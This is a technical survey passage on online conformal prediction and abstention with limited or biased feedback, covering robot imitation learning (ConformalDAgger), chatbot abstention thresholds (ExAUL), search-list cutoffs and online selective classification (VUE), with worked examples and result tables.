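The proof in their appendix averages over which labels arrive but holds the whole sequence of errors fixed. This is a problem because a label moves the cutoff, which can change whether the next step is a hit or a miss. Taking the rounds one at a time avoids this, because the random draw for the next label is still fair whatever happened earlier. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* gives a proof of this kind and states the result as an expectation. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) also describe the original guarantee as an expected one in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*.

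The difference matters because a single robot's miss rate can be far from the expected rate. If half of all runs had no misses and the other half missed 20% of the time, the expected rate would be 10%. In a single run, the gap contains the bounded term above plus a noise term, the average of (1 − obs_t/p_t)(err_t − α). At a 5% label rate and a 10% error rate, the noise is typically about 4 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 1.3 after 10,000. Long runs settle near the target, but at the 1/√(pT) rate that also limits other weighted methods.

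Each episode in the simulated task lasts at most 200 steps, and the cutoffs reset after each episode. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are short and that the gap can be large when labels are also rare.

The target also covers all steps, including those where the robot asked for help. Suppose it asks on 40% of steps, when its intervals are wide and miss only 2% of the time. Its intervals on the other 60% could then miss 15% of the time, and the overall miss rate would still be about 10%. The selective risk, which is the miss rate on steps where the robot acts alone, has no guarantee of its own, even though misses matter most when nobody is guiding the arm.

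### Stock prices with a tenth of the labels

Zhao and colleagues first tried the update on stock prices, hiding most of the labels at random. They aimed for 90% coverage and set the step size to a fixed factor times the largest recent prediction error. For comparison, they ran a version without the 1/p weight. The results below are averages over five runs on Amazon's share price, with 10% of the labels visible and a simple forecast based on the last three prices.

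| Step factor | Coverage without the weight | Average width without it | Coverage with the weight | Average width with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.3% | 47.5 | 93.7% | 425.4 |
| 0.1 | 87.6% | 16.9 | 90.3% | 47.5 |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 9.4 | 87.6% | 16.9 |

The weight improved coverage at the two smaller factors and made the intervals about nine times wider at the largest. But the results with the weight repeat those without it, one row lower, because dividing by 0.1 when every label has the same 10% chance of arriving only makes every step ten times larger. The experiment shows that the method can stay near its target with few labels, but it can't show that weighting corrects a bias, because labels that arrive at a constant rate aren't biased.

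Weighting corrects the bias that can arise when the teacher labels some kinds of steps more often than others. Suppose half of 1,000 steps are easy, with 2% misses and a 5% label rate, and half are hard, with 18% misses and a 50% label rate. On average, the teacher labels 275 steps, of which 45.5 are misses, so the unweighted miss rate is 16.5%. Dividing the labelled misses of each kind by that kind's label rate gives 0.5/0.05 = 10 misses on the easy steps and 45/0.5 = 90 on the hard ones, for a total of 100 in 1,000 steps, or the true rate of 10%.

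A method with good average coverage can also miss many times in a row, and a robot arm can do a lot of damage during such a run. With a transformer (a type of neural network) as the forecaster and a step factor of 0.1, the weighted method covered 90.2% of prices, but its longest run of consecutive misses averaged about 29 steps, compared with 9 when it had 90% of labels.

### A teacher who changes strategy

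The robot experiments test whether the method detects a change in what the teacher wants. In the simulated task, a robot learned from ten demonstrations to carry a cup to a goal. It then went through 15 episodes, and from episode 5 the teacher wanted the cup somewhere else. The simulated teacher gave unrequested labels at 20% of steps.

When the teacher's goal changed, the share of steps under the teacher's control rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30% with EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 40% and later settled at 20%, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 100% and settled at 40%. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy was also closer to the teacher's. The robot asked for less help with SafeDAgger and more with LazyDAgger. All the methods did about equally well when the teacher's goal stayed the same, and they also differed little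 when the robot started from a different position.

The change of goal resembles the hidden shift in the example of the thousand cases. The robot's surroundings look the same and only the teacher's actions reveal the new goal, so policies trained on the old demonstrations may keep agreeing with each other. ConformalDAgger receives the random labels while the robot is still acting alone, and its interval then widens until the robot starts asking the teacher for help.

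Some of the advantage may come from how the researchers set up the comparison. They measured EnsembleDAgger's misses against an interval of three standard deviations around the predictions of only three policies, a rough measure of uncertainty. They also chose settings that would make each method ask few questions before the change. With a lower limit, EnsembleDAgger learned the new goal faster, but both it and ConformalDAgger then asked for help at 70% to 80% of steps from the first episode. ConformalDAgger was less sensitive to the limit and adapted at values from 0.03 to 0.15. However, its 20% miss rate is twice the 10% target that Zhao and colleagues used for the stock prices and the real arm.

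On the real arm, the robot learned from 50 demonstrations to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard in a straight stroke. The teacher then switched to a zigzag. The robot requested up to about 35 timesteps of help under ConformalDAgger, far more than when the teacher kept to straight strokes. Its requests increased only slightly under EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger. Under LazyDAgger, it requested about as much help as under ConformalDAgger when it requested any, but it didn't do so in every episode, so it collected less data. After retraining, the robot produced a clearer zigzag with ConformalDAgger than with EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger, though Zhao and colleagues judged this by looking at the paths.

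### Using what the operator already knows

The original update uses no prior information about how large the robot's errors usually are. The operator may have such information from earlier runs, and it is worth using when there are few labels. Wang and colleagues add it through online mirror descent, which makes updates on a transformed scale.

The operator supplies a prior, a guess at how the scores are distributed. Let F(q) be the share of scores that the prior places below q. The method tracks F(q) + σq, where σ is a small positive constant. It adds the same weighted correction, (γ/p_t)(err_t − α)obs_t, to this quantity and converts the result back into a cutoff. For small steps, this roughly amounts to dividing the usual movement by the sum of σ and the prior's density at q.

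The cutoff therefore moves in larger steps where the prior density of scores is low and in smaller steps where it is high, since a small change there affects many hits and misses. If the density plus σ is 2 near the expected scores and 0.2 far from them, the 18γ jump from a labeled miss becomes 9γ and 90γ, respectively.

The new mirror version keeps the expected coverage guarantee and also limits regret, the extra quantile loss from its cutoffs compared with the best single cutoff chosen in hindsight. With α at 0.1, this loss penalizes each unit a cutoff is too low nine times as much as each unit it is too high. An earlier Bayesian method also uses a prior, but it has no coverage guarantee, must store all past scores, and solves an optimization problem at every step. The mirror version needs only the current cutoff and a formula.

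Wang and colleagues tested it on 2,400 attempts to locate a device inside three buildings from the strength of its wireless signals. They trained the location model on 1,000 samples from the first building, 2,000 from the second and 8,000 from the third, and supplied labels for 50%, 30% and 10% of cases respectively. Because the buildings with less training data got more labels, this is a better test of weighting than the stock prices. The mirror version's miss rate approached the 10% target, while the Bayesian method ended above it. The mirror version also had a lower total quantile loss than the original update.

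The prior doesn't fully make up for missing labels. The coverage bound still contains 1/p, where p is the smallest label probability, and it loosens if the prior has a sharp peak. The method also needs the correct label probabilities, which the researchers knew in this test because they had set them.

### When people correct what looks wrong

In the building test, labels were more common where the model was expected to be worse, but within each building, which labels arrived was random. A person watching a robot steps in when she sees a problem, such as an arm about to knock over a cup, so her corrections aren't a random sample.

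Other work on imitation learning relies on this. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) presents a method that learns to imitate the human rule for stepping in and gives high values to situations where the agent's action differs from the expert's. People also react late, and *Faithful Dynamic Imitation Learning from Human Intervention with Dynamic Regret Minimization* (Ling, Gan and colleagues, 2025) lists this delay among the causes of flawed correction data.

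Suppose the robot takes 1,000 actions and 100 are wrong. The teacher corrects 20% of the wrong ones and takes over during 2% of the right ones, doing what the robot would have done anyway. This produces 20 labeled errors and 18 labeled correct actions. The error rate among labeled actions is 20 out of 38, or 53%, although the true rate is 10%.

Dividing by the overall label rate doesn't help. The teacher labels 3.8% of actions, so the division counts each label about 26 times and gives an estimate of 526 errors per thousand actions. A robot that is wrong 52.6% of the time, with a teacher who labels a random 3.8% of its actions, would produce the same 38 labels on average, so an operator can't tell from the corrections which of the two robots they have.

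The update goes wrong in a predictable way. It stops drifting when labeled misses make up 10% of labels, whatever the true rate is. If the teacher labels a share m of misses and a share c of hits, the true miss rate e at that point satisfies

e/(1 − e) = (α/(1 − α)) × (c/m).

With m at 20% and c at 2%, e is about 1.1%, so the interval is much wider than it needs to be and the robot asks too many questions. In ConformalDAgger, asking limits this problem, because a robot that asks at every step gets a label for both hits and misses. Its interval would shrink until it stopped asking, and the teacher's selective corrections would then widen it again.

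The opposite pattern, where the teacher labels hits more often than misses, is more dangerous. She may interrupt clumsy movements that would have worked and overlook smooth ones that are slightly off. If she labels 4% of hits and 2% of misses, the cutoff settles where the true miss rate is 18%, although the miss rate among labeled movements is the 10% that the operator asked for.

Weighting the labels could fix both cases if the operator knew m and c. In the first example, each labeled error would count 5 times and each labeled correct action 50 times, which gives 100 errors and 900 correct actions. But estimating m requires knowing how many errors the teacher let pass, which the corrections don't record. Getting the overall label rate wrong by a constant factor does much less harm. If labels arrive at random 10% of the time and the software assumes 20%, the steps are half as large as intended,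 but they still move the cutoff toward the right error rate.

The experiments with ConformalDAgger don't test this assumption, because the researchers built it into the setup. On the real arm, the software prompted the teacher at random with a probability of 20% to keep the rate of unrequested corrections steady. An operator who wants the same guarantee also needs to prompt the teacher at random. The software can use every correction to retrain the policy, but while the robot acts alone, it should update the cutoff only at the randomly selected steps.

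## Chatbots and search tools rated only on the answers they give

Chatbots and search tools get their labels by acting, as a lender does. A user can give a chatbot's answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down, but if the chatbot says "I don't know", there is nothing to rate, and nobody finds out whether the answer it held back was right. Similarly, a user can pick out the right document only if the search tool lists it.

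If users rate every answer, the operator can count the wrong ones, and the threshold update from the first section works unchanged. But that update limits wrong answers as a share of all questions. A chatbot that abstains on 90% of questions and gets half of the rest wrong has an error rate of 5% by that measure, but its selective risk, the error rate among the questions it answers, is 50%.

An operator could instead update the threshold only after answered questions. The number of wrong answers would then exceed α times the number of answers by at most a fixed amount. But if an unlucky run of wrong answers pushed the threshold above every confidence score, the chatbot would stop answering, get no more ratings and never start again. To avoid this, the update also needs to penalize abstaining.

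### Thresholds as bandit arms

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) treats the choice of threshold as a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler pulls one arm per round and sees only what that arm pays. Here each arm is a threshold on a grid from 0 to 1. The paper's algorithm, ExAUL, keeps a weight for each threshold and draws one at random each round, favoring those with higher weights. The chatbot answers if its confidence reaches the drawn threshold. ExAUL then computes a loss and reduces the weights of thresholds that did badly.

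The loss for a round is

(a + λd)/(1 + λ)

where a is 1 if the chatbot abstains and 0 if it answers. The error term d is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and α for an abstention. The constant λ sets how much errors matter compared with abstentions, and Lee and colleagues set it to √T, where T is the number of questions. With 30,000 questions and a target α of 10%, λ is about 173. A wrong answer then costs 0.99, an abstention 0.11 and a right answer nothing.

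The penalty for abstaining keeps the chatbot from abstaining forever. If it abstains on everything, the high thresholds lose a little weight with every question, until ExAUL starts to draw lower thresholds again.

This loss is stricter than the operator's target. Answering gives a lower loss than abstaining only if the chance of an error is below α + 1/λ, or 10.6% here, and this applies at each level of confidence separately. Suppose the chatbot is very confident on 500 questions, with 2% wrong, and fairly confident on another 300, with 15% wrong. If it answered all 800, it would make 55 errors, a selective risk of 6.9%, within the target. But answering the 300 would add about 45 to the loss and abstaining on them only about 32, so the threshold with the lowest loss leaves them unanswered.

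### From regret to selective risk

Lee and colleagues prove that any limit on regret (here, the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single threshold) implies a limit on selective risk. A short proof compares the algorithm with a threshold of 1, which always abstains because every confidence score is below 1.

Suppose the chatbot answers N of T questions and gets E of them wrong. Multiply all losses by 1 + λ to remove the fraction. The algorithm's total is then λE + (T − N)(1 + λα), and the total for always abstaining is T(1 + λα). The best threshold does at least as well as always abstaining, so the difference between these totals is at most (1 + λ) times the regret:

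λE − N(1 + λα) ≤ (1 + λ) × regret.

Dividing by λN and setting λ to √T gives

E/N − α ≤ 1/√T + (1 + 1/√T) × regret/N.

The left side is the selective risk minus the target. If regret grows like √T and the chatbot answers a steady share of questions, the right side shrinks to zero. If it rarely answers, N is small and the bound is loose.

The lemma holds however the questions are chosen, even if someone studies the chatbot's earlier behavior and picks each question to fool it, as long as they can't see the threshold it is about to draw.

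### Feedback unlocking

The lemma is useful only if regret is low, and standard bandit algorithms learn too slowly here because they update only the arm they drew. With 1,000 thresholds and 30,000 questions, the regret bound for one such algorithm, Exp3-IX, is above 40,000, which is uninformative because the total loss can't exceed 30,000.

ExAUL gets more from each rating by updating every threshold that would have led to the same decision, which Lee and colleagues call feedback unlocking. Suppose the thresholds run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the chatbot's confidence on a question is 0.72. If ExAUL draws 0.3, the chatbot answers and the user rates the answer. All eight thresholds from 0 to 0.7 would have produced the same answer and rating, so ExAUL can update all eight. If it draws 0.9, the chatbot abstains, as it would have at 0.8 or 1, and there is no rating to show how the other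 eight thresholds would have done.

The algorithm also corrects for how often it draws a threshold on each side. It uses inverse probability weighting, dividing the loss by the probability of drawing a threshold on that side, with a small constant added to the probability to keep the result from becoming too large. When all eleven thresholds have equal weight, the chatbot answers with probability 8/11, so the loss from a wrong answer is multiplied by about 1.4. If the eight lower thresholds later hold only 5% of the weight, that loss is multiplied by nearly 20.

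With unlocking, the regret bound grows like √(T ln H), where T is the number of questions and H is the number of thresholds, so adding thresholds hardly affects it. For 1,000 thresholds and 30,000 questions, regret is at most about 2,070 with 95% probability. This guarantee is still weak, because a chatbot that answers half of the questions could have a selective risk 14 percentage points above the target. Reducing that excess to one point would take about six million questions.

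The random draws may also give users wrong answers, because a rated chatbot, like a lender, explores by taking a risk. It answers questions that it would otherwise have left alone.

### Question answering and dialogue

In the experiments, ExAUL did much better than its worst-case bound. Lee and colleagues tested two chatbots, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, on two public sets of questions, TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions. They measured confidence by how well an answer agreed with five other sampled answers to the same question. A third model, GPT-5.4-nano, stood in for the user and rated each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The table gives the selective risk after 30,000 questions from Natural Questions, with a target of 20%.

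| Method | GPT-5.4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Bandit algorithm without unlocking | 24.6% | 34.4% |
| ExAUL | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| Similar algorithm that sees every label | 16.6% | 17.2% |

The algorithm with full labels ended furthest below the target, probably because it came closest to the lowest-loss threshold, which is stricter than the target requires. The figures also depend on the simulated user, GPT-5.4-nano, which agreed with human judges on 91.7% of about 4,300 answers, so the true selective risk could be several points higher or lower.

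When the questions switched from TriviaQA to Natural Questions halfway through, errors rose sharply under the algorithm without unlocking, but ExAUL controlled them. ExAUL was less effective when most questions were hard. In a test with 60,000 questions and a 10% target, GPT-5.4's selective risk was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions and 13.8% when four fifths did.

Part of the reason is that GPT-5.4's confidence doesn't predict its accuracy well enough on the harder set. It had the highest possible confidence score on 44.5% of those questions, and 14.8% of those answers were wrong. No threshold can separate these wrong answers from the right ones, because they all have the same score. If the target is below 14.8%, ExAUL therefore moves toward abstaining on everything, and the selective risk is measured on the few answers it still gives.

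The average also hides a difference between users. In every mixture, the selective risk was roughly 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA. The answers given to people who asked the harder kind of question were about three times as likely to be wrong, and the guarantee doesn't limit the error rate for them as a group.

For the dialogue test, GPT-5.4-mini asked questions about a passage of text and moved on to a new passage after at most ten turns. GPT-5.4 answered, and another copy of GPT-5.4-mini rated the answers. Over 15,000 questions, the selective risk fell to about 11%, just above the 10% target, compared with about 19% for a chatbot that always answered.

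In another test, GPT-5.4-mini picked questions meant to make the chatbot fail. It was given a record of which earlier questions the chatbot had answered and whether the answers were right. At first it picked only hard questions, and ExAUL abstained more. GPT-5.4-mini then mixed hard questions on which the chatbot was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident. ExAUL still kept the selective risk below the 20% target.

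The method can also screen individual claims within a long answer. Lee and colleagues split 987 answers by GPT-5.4-nano into 3,528 claims and went through them five times, with a target of 30%. The share of false claims fell from 47.8% to 25.4%, but ExAUL kept only 31.8% of the claims. Someone would still have to turn the remaining claims back into a readable answer.

### Search tools that see only what they list

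A search tool gives its user a list of documents instead of a single answer. If the right document is on the list, the user picks it, and the tool learns its score. If it isn't, the user reports that the search failed, and the tool learns only that the score was below the cutoff. This is semi-bandit feedback. (Higher scores mean better matches here, so raising the cutoff shortens the list.)

The tool sees in every round whether it missed, so it could use the threshold update from the first section. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, object that this update is very sensitive to the scale of the scores and the step size. The update also controls only average coverage. A tool that listed every document 90% of the time and none the other 10% would have 90% coverage but be useless.

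They would rather estimate the right cutoff directly. For 90% coverage, this is the score that 10% of right documents fall below. But the tool never observes the lowest scores. If it leaves failed searches out of the estimate, it raises the cutoff to exclude the lowest 10% of the scores it can observe, then does the same with those that remain. Coverage falls from 90% to 81%, then 73%, and after seven rounds to 48%. The lender that retrained on its own loans raised its cutoff in much the same way.

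Ge and colleagues prevent this with three rules:

1. Start by listing everything, and raise the cutoff only as far as the data clearly justify. The algorithm adds a safety margin of √(ln T/t) to the estimated share of right documents below any cutoff, where T is the planned number of searches and t the number so far.
2. After a failed search, record the current cutoff in place of the unseen score.
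3. Never lower the cutoff.

The second rule works because the algorithm needs only the share of scores below the ideal cutoff, not their exact values. Suppose the ideal cutoff is 0.40 and the current one is 0.30. A right document with a score of 0.12 doesn't appear on the list, so the algorithm records 0.30, which is wrong but still below 0.40, so the share is correct. If the current cutoff had passed 0.40, the recorded score would be above 0.40 too, and the share would be wrong. The safety margin makes this unlikely, and the third rule keeps the algorithm from relying on the part of the record it filled in.

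With these rules, the cutoff never rises above the ideal one with probability at least 1 − 2/T, so coverage is at least 90% for every search, not just on average. The extra loss from lists that are too long grows only slightly faster than √T if this loss changes smoothly with coverage. In tests on image classification, document retrieval and auction prices, the sets approached the best possible ones and kept their coverage. Each of the three simpler methods tested for comparison either had a worse total loss or missed the coverage target.

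At first, this caution makes the lists too long to use. In a run of 10,000 searches, the margin stays above 10 percentage points for the first 921, so the tool lists every document. Its coverage target is still about 94% after 5,000 searches and 93% after 10,000. Since users can't look through millions of documents per search, an operator would have to start with the longest list they tolerate, and the guarantee would then hold only if that list is already long enough.

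It also requires that all searches come from one unchanging source. If the scores of right documents fall because users start asking about something new, the cutoff should fall too, but the third rule forbids it.

### Search when the data keep changing

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* drops that requirement by treating each cutoff as a bandit arm, as ExAUL does with thresholds. Its algorithm, OCP-Unlock+, learns the most when the list contains the right document. With the same grid of eleven cutoffs, suppose the right document scores 0.72. If the algorithm draws 0.4, the user finds the document, and the document's score shows how all eleven cutoffs would have done. If it draws 0.8, the search fails. This means 0.9 and 1 would also have failed, but it doesn't show whether a lower cutoff would have succeeded. The algorithm fills in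 a value for the lower cutoffs that ranks them above the ones that failed.

The paper's lemma linking regret to coverage has a gap. It bounds the difference between the miss rate and the target α by the average regret plus a correction term, which the paper describes as shrinking. But the correction term contains the difference itself, so the lemma assumes part of what it should prove. Comparing directly with a cutoff of 0, which lists everything and never misses, fixes this. A miss adds (1 − α)(1 − 2α) more loss than a hit, apart from a small term for the length of the list. So the miss rate is at most the average regret divided by (1 − α)(1 − 2α), plus a small remainder.

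This repair also shows that the algorithm can be too cautious. As average regret shrinks to zero, so does the miss rate, instead of settling at the target. Lists may therefore be longer than the operator asked for.

The experiments partly fit this. When predicting aircraft wing noise with a target miss rate of 10%, OCP-Unlock+ missed less than 10% of the time and produced larger sets than the method of Ge and colleagues. On ImageNet images, with a 15% target and a scoring function that changed over time, its miss rate approached the target over 50,000 rounds, while the older method's miss rate kept falling.

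### One guess at a time

Sometimes a user confirms or rejects a single guess. In *Efficient Online Set-valued Classification with Bandit Feedback*, Wang and Qiao (2024) learn prediction sets from this kind of feedback. The sets must contain the right answer 95% of the time within each class, so good results on common classes can't make up for poor ones on rare classes.

The system draws a guess at random, using a known probability for each class, and applies inverse probability weighting. If it guesses "cat" with a probability of 25% and the user confirms it, that picture counts four times toward the cutoff for cats. If the user rejects the guess, the system ignores the picture because its true class is unknown. The weights correct the bias from learning only on pictures that are easy for the system to classify.

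The method requires every class to have some minimum chance of being guessed. Coverage in each class then approaches the target at a rate of 1/√T, as long as the class keeps a steady share of the cases. With ten equally common classes and guesses spread evenly among them, the noise from guessing alone allows a gap of 3.5 percentage points between coverage and the target in each class after a million cases. In tests on three image datasets, coverage approached 95% in every class over about 6,000 batches of 256 images.

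A model that guesses evenly among ten equally common classes is also wrong 90% of the time. That may be acceptable in a training phase, but not in a service that people rely on. Wang and Qiao also tried guessing in proportion to the model's estimated probabilities, which let the model learn faster. These guesses are better, but the weights become very large for classes to which the model assigns a low probability.

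### When the system sees only success and cost

Some systems get even less information than a search tool. A ride-sharing platform may ask several drivers whether they are free and then learn only whether one of them took the ride, not which other drivers would have accepted. Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* for a method that must reach a target success rate at low cost.

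The platform chooses among n rules, such as asking all drivers within a certain distance. The algorithm gives success a weight, which it raises after each failure and lowers after each success, using the same kind of update that moves a threshold. In each round it picks the rule for which the estimated cost, minus the weight times the estimated chance of success, is lowest. A high weight therefore leads it to ask larger groups of drivers.

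Standard methods cap such a price at fixed upper and lower limits. The running total then omits some failures, and the first section's argument, which relies on all the intermediate values cancelling, no longer holds. Gollapudi and colleagues leave the price uncapped and change the decision at the limits instead. They assume that asking every driver always succeeds, so the platform does this when the price reaches the upper limit, and the price comes back down. When the price reaches zero, the platform asks nobody, which always fails, and the price goes back up.

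The success rate then approaches the target for any sequence of requests. With a 90% target, a maximum cost of 1 and a step size of 1/√T, the gap is at most about 10 percentage points after 10,000 requests and 1 point after a million. The cost guarantee holds only if the requests come from an unchanging source. The extra cost compared with the best policy then grows roughly like √(nT). If the rules are cutoffs on a continuous score, it grows like T^(2/3), so the system needs eight times as many requests to halve the extra cost per request.

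It seems odd to fail a customer on purpose because earlier requests went well. The step keeps the success rate from rising above the target, but few operators would mind a higher rate. An operator could skip the step and keep the lower limit on success, though perhaps not the guarantee on cost.

### Wrong ratings

All these guarantees concern users' feedback, which may differ from the truth. People who ask a chatbot a question often don't know the answer, so they may approve a wrong one that sounds plausible. They may also reject a right answer because it is unwelcome.

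Suppose users approve a share u of wrong answers and reject a share v of right ones. If the chatbot holds the share of rejected answers at α, its true selective risk is

(α − v)/(1 − u − v).

If a chatbot uses user ratings to hold the error rate of its answers to 10%, users who approve a fifth of the wrong answers let the true error rate rise to 12.5%. If users instead reject 8% of the right answers, the true rate has to fall to 2.2% to meet the target, so the chatbot abstains far more than it needs to. If they reject 10% or more, no chatbot can meet the target by answering, however accurate it is.

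Lee and colleagues tested this by changing some ratings at random. ExAUL learned from the altered ratings, and the table shows its selective risk measured against the original ones, again with a 20% target on Natural Questions.

| Ratings | GPT-5.4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| 10% of right answers rejected | 19.9% | 18.7% |
| 20% of right answers rejected | 22.4% | 18.3% |
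| 10% of wrong answers approved | 18.5% | 20.8% |
| 20% of wrong answers approved | 19.5% | 22.3% |
| 20% of all ratings reversed | 22.9% | 19.7% |

For Llama, the selective risk moved in the direction the formula gives, rising with lenient users and falling with harsh ones. For GPT-5.4, it rose with harsh users too, probably because of the tied confidence scores. Of the answers with the highest score, 14.8% were wrong, and when users also reject a fifth of the right ones, about 32% look wrong, which is above the 20% target. ExAUL therefore moves toward abstaining on everything, and the selective risk depends on the few answers it still gives, many of them from early on or from random exploration.

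An operator can estimate u and v by having experts check a random sample of rated answers, then aim for a rejection rate of α(1 − u − v) + v. With u at 20% and v at 8%, a target of 10% actual errors becomes a target of 15.2% rejections. This works only if users make each kind of mistake equally often, however confident the chatbot is. If confident errors fool them most easily, the correction is too small where the chatbot is most likely to answer. The experiment changed ratings at random, so it didn't test for this.

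### Missing ratings

ExAUL assumes that users rate every answer, but many users never rate anything. Leaving out the unrated answers is a problem because it has the same effect as counting them as right. A right answer has a loss of zero, so it changes no weights.

The chatbot still receives the full penalty for every abstention, because abstentions need no rating. If users rate a random fifth of its answers, the penalty for a wrong answer falls to a fifth of its full value on average. With a 10% target, the chatbot would then answer any question on which its chance of being wrong is below about 50%.

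If users rate answers at random and the operator knows they rate one in five, the operator can correct for the missing ratings by counting each one it receives five times. This correction fails if users are more likely to rate wrong answers than right ones, as it did for the robot whose teacher stepped in mainly when something looked wrong.

None of the methods in this section applies when autonomous actions produce no feedback, as with a safety monitor that never learns whether its verdicts were right. Without ratings, ExAUL would still penalize every abstention but never record a wrong answer, so it would end up answering everything, like the agent that treated missing feedback as success.

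## A classifier that gets the label only when it abstains

A smart speaker or a battery-powered sensor can classify an input with its own small model or send it to a larger, more accurate model on a cloud server, but sending it takes time and power. Like the agent in the first section, the device gets a label only when it defers, and the cloud model is its mentor. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, worked out how few mistakes such a device can make and how many extra requests that takes. They call each request an abstention.

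### Apple tasting and "I don't know"

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied an early version of the problem, called apple tasting. A learner gives each case one of two answers but sees the label only after one of them, just as a person learns whether an apple is bad only by biting into it. To learn, it must sometimes give the revealing answer when it expects the other one to be right. In *Apple Tasting* (2023), Raman, Subedi and colleagues assume that some rule in a known class fits all the data. They prove that, depending on the class, the expected number of mistakes over T cases stays constant or grows like √T or T. The √T growth is due to the missing labels, since it could not occur if the learner saw every label. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a version in which the learner also chooses the order of the cases.

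In apple tasting, one of the two answers doubles as a request for the label. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) separates answering from requesting the label. Its learner can say "I don't know", and it sees the label only then. Any other answer must be right, and there must be a limit on how often it says "I don't know". The simplest method keeps a list of all the rules that fit the labels so far. It answers when they agree and says "I don't know" when they differ. Each label rules out at least one rule, so with N rules it needs at most N − 1 labels. In one example, a bar owner wants to predict fights, knowing that one regular starts them and another prevents them. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner says "I don't know" at most 89 times.

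This works only if one of the rules is always right, and never guessing can require many labels. Suppose there are 40 yes/no features, and the answer is "yes" only if certain ones are all present. A learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that isn't allowed to be wrong can need on the order of a million labels. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies the cases between these extremes.

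Li and colleagues' learner eventually stops returning "I don't know". The small device may have to keep sending some inputs to the cloud indefinitely, because they are too hard for any rule it can run.

### How VUE works

The device starts with a fixed list of N rules, each of which either assigns an input a class or abstains. In a list of ten, nine could be deferral thresholds of 0.50, 0.55 and so on up to 0.90, while the tenth abstains on everything. The always-abstaining rule ensures that at least one rule never makes a mistake. Gangrade and colleagues compare the device with the error-free rule that abstains least, chosen in hindsight. They count the device's mistakes and how many more times it abstains than that rule does.

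Their algorithm, VUE (versioned uniform explorer), handles each input as follows:

1. Look up the response of every surviving rule. A rule survives until a label shows that it was wrong.
2. If all the responses are the same, give that response.
3. If they differ, toss a coin that comes up heads with probability p.
4. On heads, abstain, get the label, and remove every rule that would have given a wrong class. Rules that would have abstained stay.
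5. On tails, give a class that some surviving rule would give. No label arrives, and the list stays as it is.

The always-abstaining rule is never removed, so the remaining rules can agree only on abstaining. The device therefore tosses the coin for every input that at least one of them would answer. This is random deferral, but VUE uses the labels to remove a rule after a single observed mistake, not to estimate an error rate.

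If p is 1%, then each time a rule is about to be wrong, the device has a 1% chance of asking the cloud instead and discovering the error. On average, the device removes the rule on the hundredth such occasion, or the 1/p-th in general. The rule has a 37% chance of surviving 100 mistakes and a 5% chance of surviving 300.

The timing of the mistakes doesn't matter. Once it starts to fail, a rule that was right 50,000 times lasts no longer than one that was bad from the start, because its good record doesn't protect it. Even an opponent who has watched everything the device did can't get around this, because he has to choose the next input before the coin toss.

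### One hundred thousand inputs

Gangrade and colleagues prove that both of the following bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ over T inputs:

mistakes ≤ 9N ln(2N/δ) / p

extra abstentions ≤ pT + √(2p(1 − p)T ln(2/δ)) + 2 ln(2/δ)

With 10 rules, 100,000 inputs, a p of 1% and 95% confidence, the second bound is about 1,100 extra abstentions, including the 1,000 expected heads. The first bound is nearly 54,000 mistakes, more than half of all inputs.

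A more direct count shows that most of that figure arises because the proof is loose. Each time the device is about to give a wrong answer, there is a 1% chance that the coin comes up heads and at least one rule drops out. At most nine rules can drop out, so the device makes at most 9 × 99, or 891, mistakes on average. With 95% probability it makes fewer than 1,450. The published bound is much higher because the proof limits each rule's mistakes separately, with enough confidence that all ten limits hold at once, and then adds the limits together.

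The table shows the effect of changing p, again for 10 rules and 100,000 inputs.

| p | Extra abstentions, published bound | Mistakes, published bound | Average mistakes, direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,265 | 5,392 | at most 81 |
| 1% | 1,093 | 53,923 | at most 891 |
| 0.1% | 135 | 539,230 | at most 8,991 |

The device can make close to 891 mistakes if its inputs arrive in an unlucky order. Suppose its first errors all have a confidence between 0.50 and 0.55. Only the lowest threshold lets these through, and removing that threshold takes about a hundred errors. If the next errors fall between 0.55 and 0.60, removing the second threshold takes another hundred, and so on through all nine. Gangrade and colleagues use a similar example to show that VUE's mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rules. They don't know whether another method could avoid this without losing the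 best rate in T.

### Why the trade-off can't be beaten

Extra abstentions grow like pT and mistakes like 1/p. If the operator sets p to T^(−μ), for some μ between 0 and 1, the device makes on the order of T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) extra abstentions. At μ = 1/2, both grow like √T.

No method can improve on both at once, as an example with two rules and one input shows. Suppose the device sees the same input 100,000 times and can either say "yes" or abstain. If the label is always "yes", every abstention is unnecessary. But if one label in a thousand is "no", the only error-free rule is to abstain every time.

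Suppose the device would abstain 1,000 times in the first world. In the second, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 labels in a row are "yes". If they are, the device has the same information as in the first world, so it answers the other 99,000 inputs and gets about 99 wrong. It therefore makes at least 36 mistakes on average in the second world, whatever method it uses. VUE with a p of 1% would make about 63.

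In general, the product of extra abstentions and mistakes must grow at least in proportion to T. A better confidence score wouldn't help in this example, because all the inputs are identical. The argument also holds without an opponent, since the labels in the second world are random draws at a fixed rate.

### What a rate leaves open

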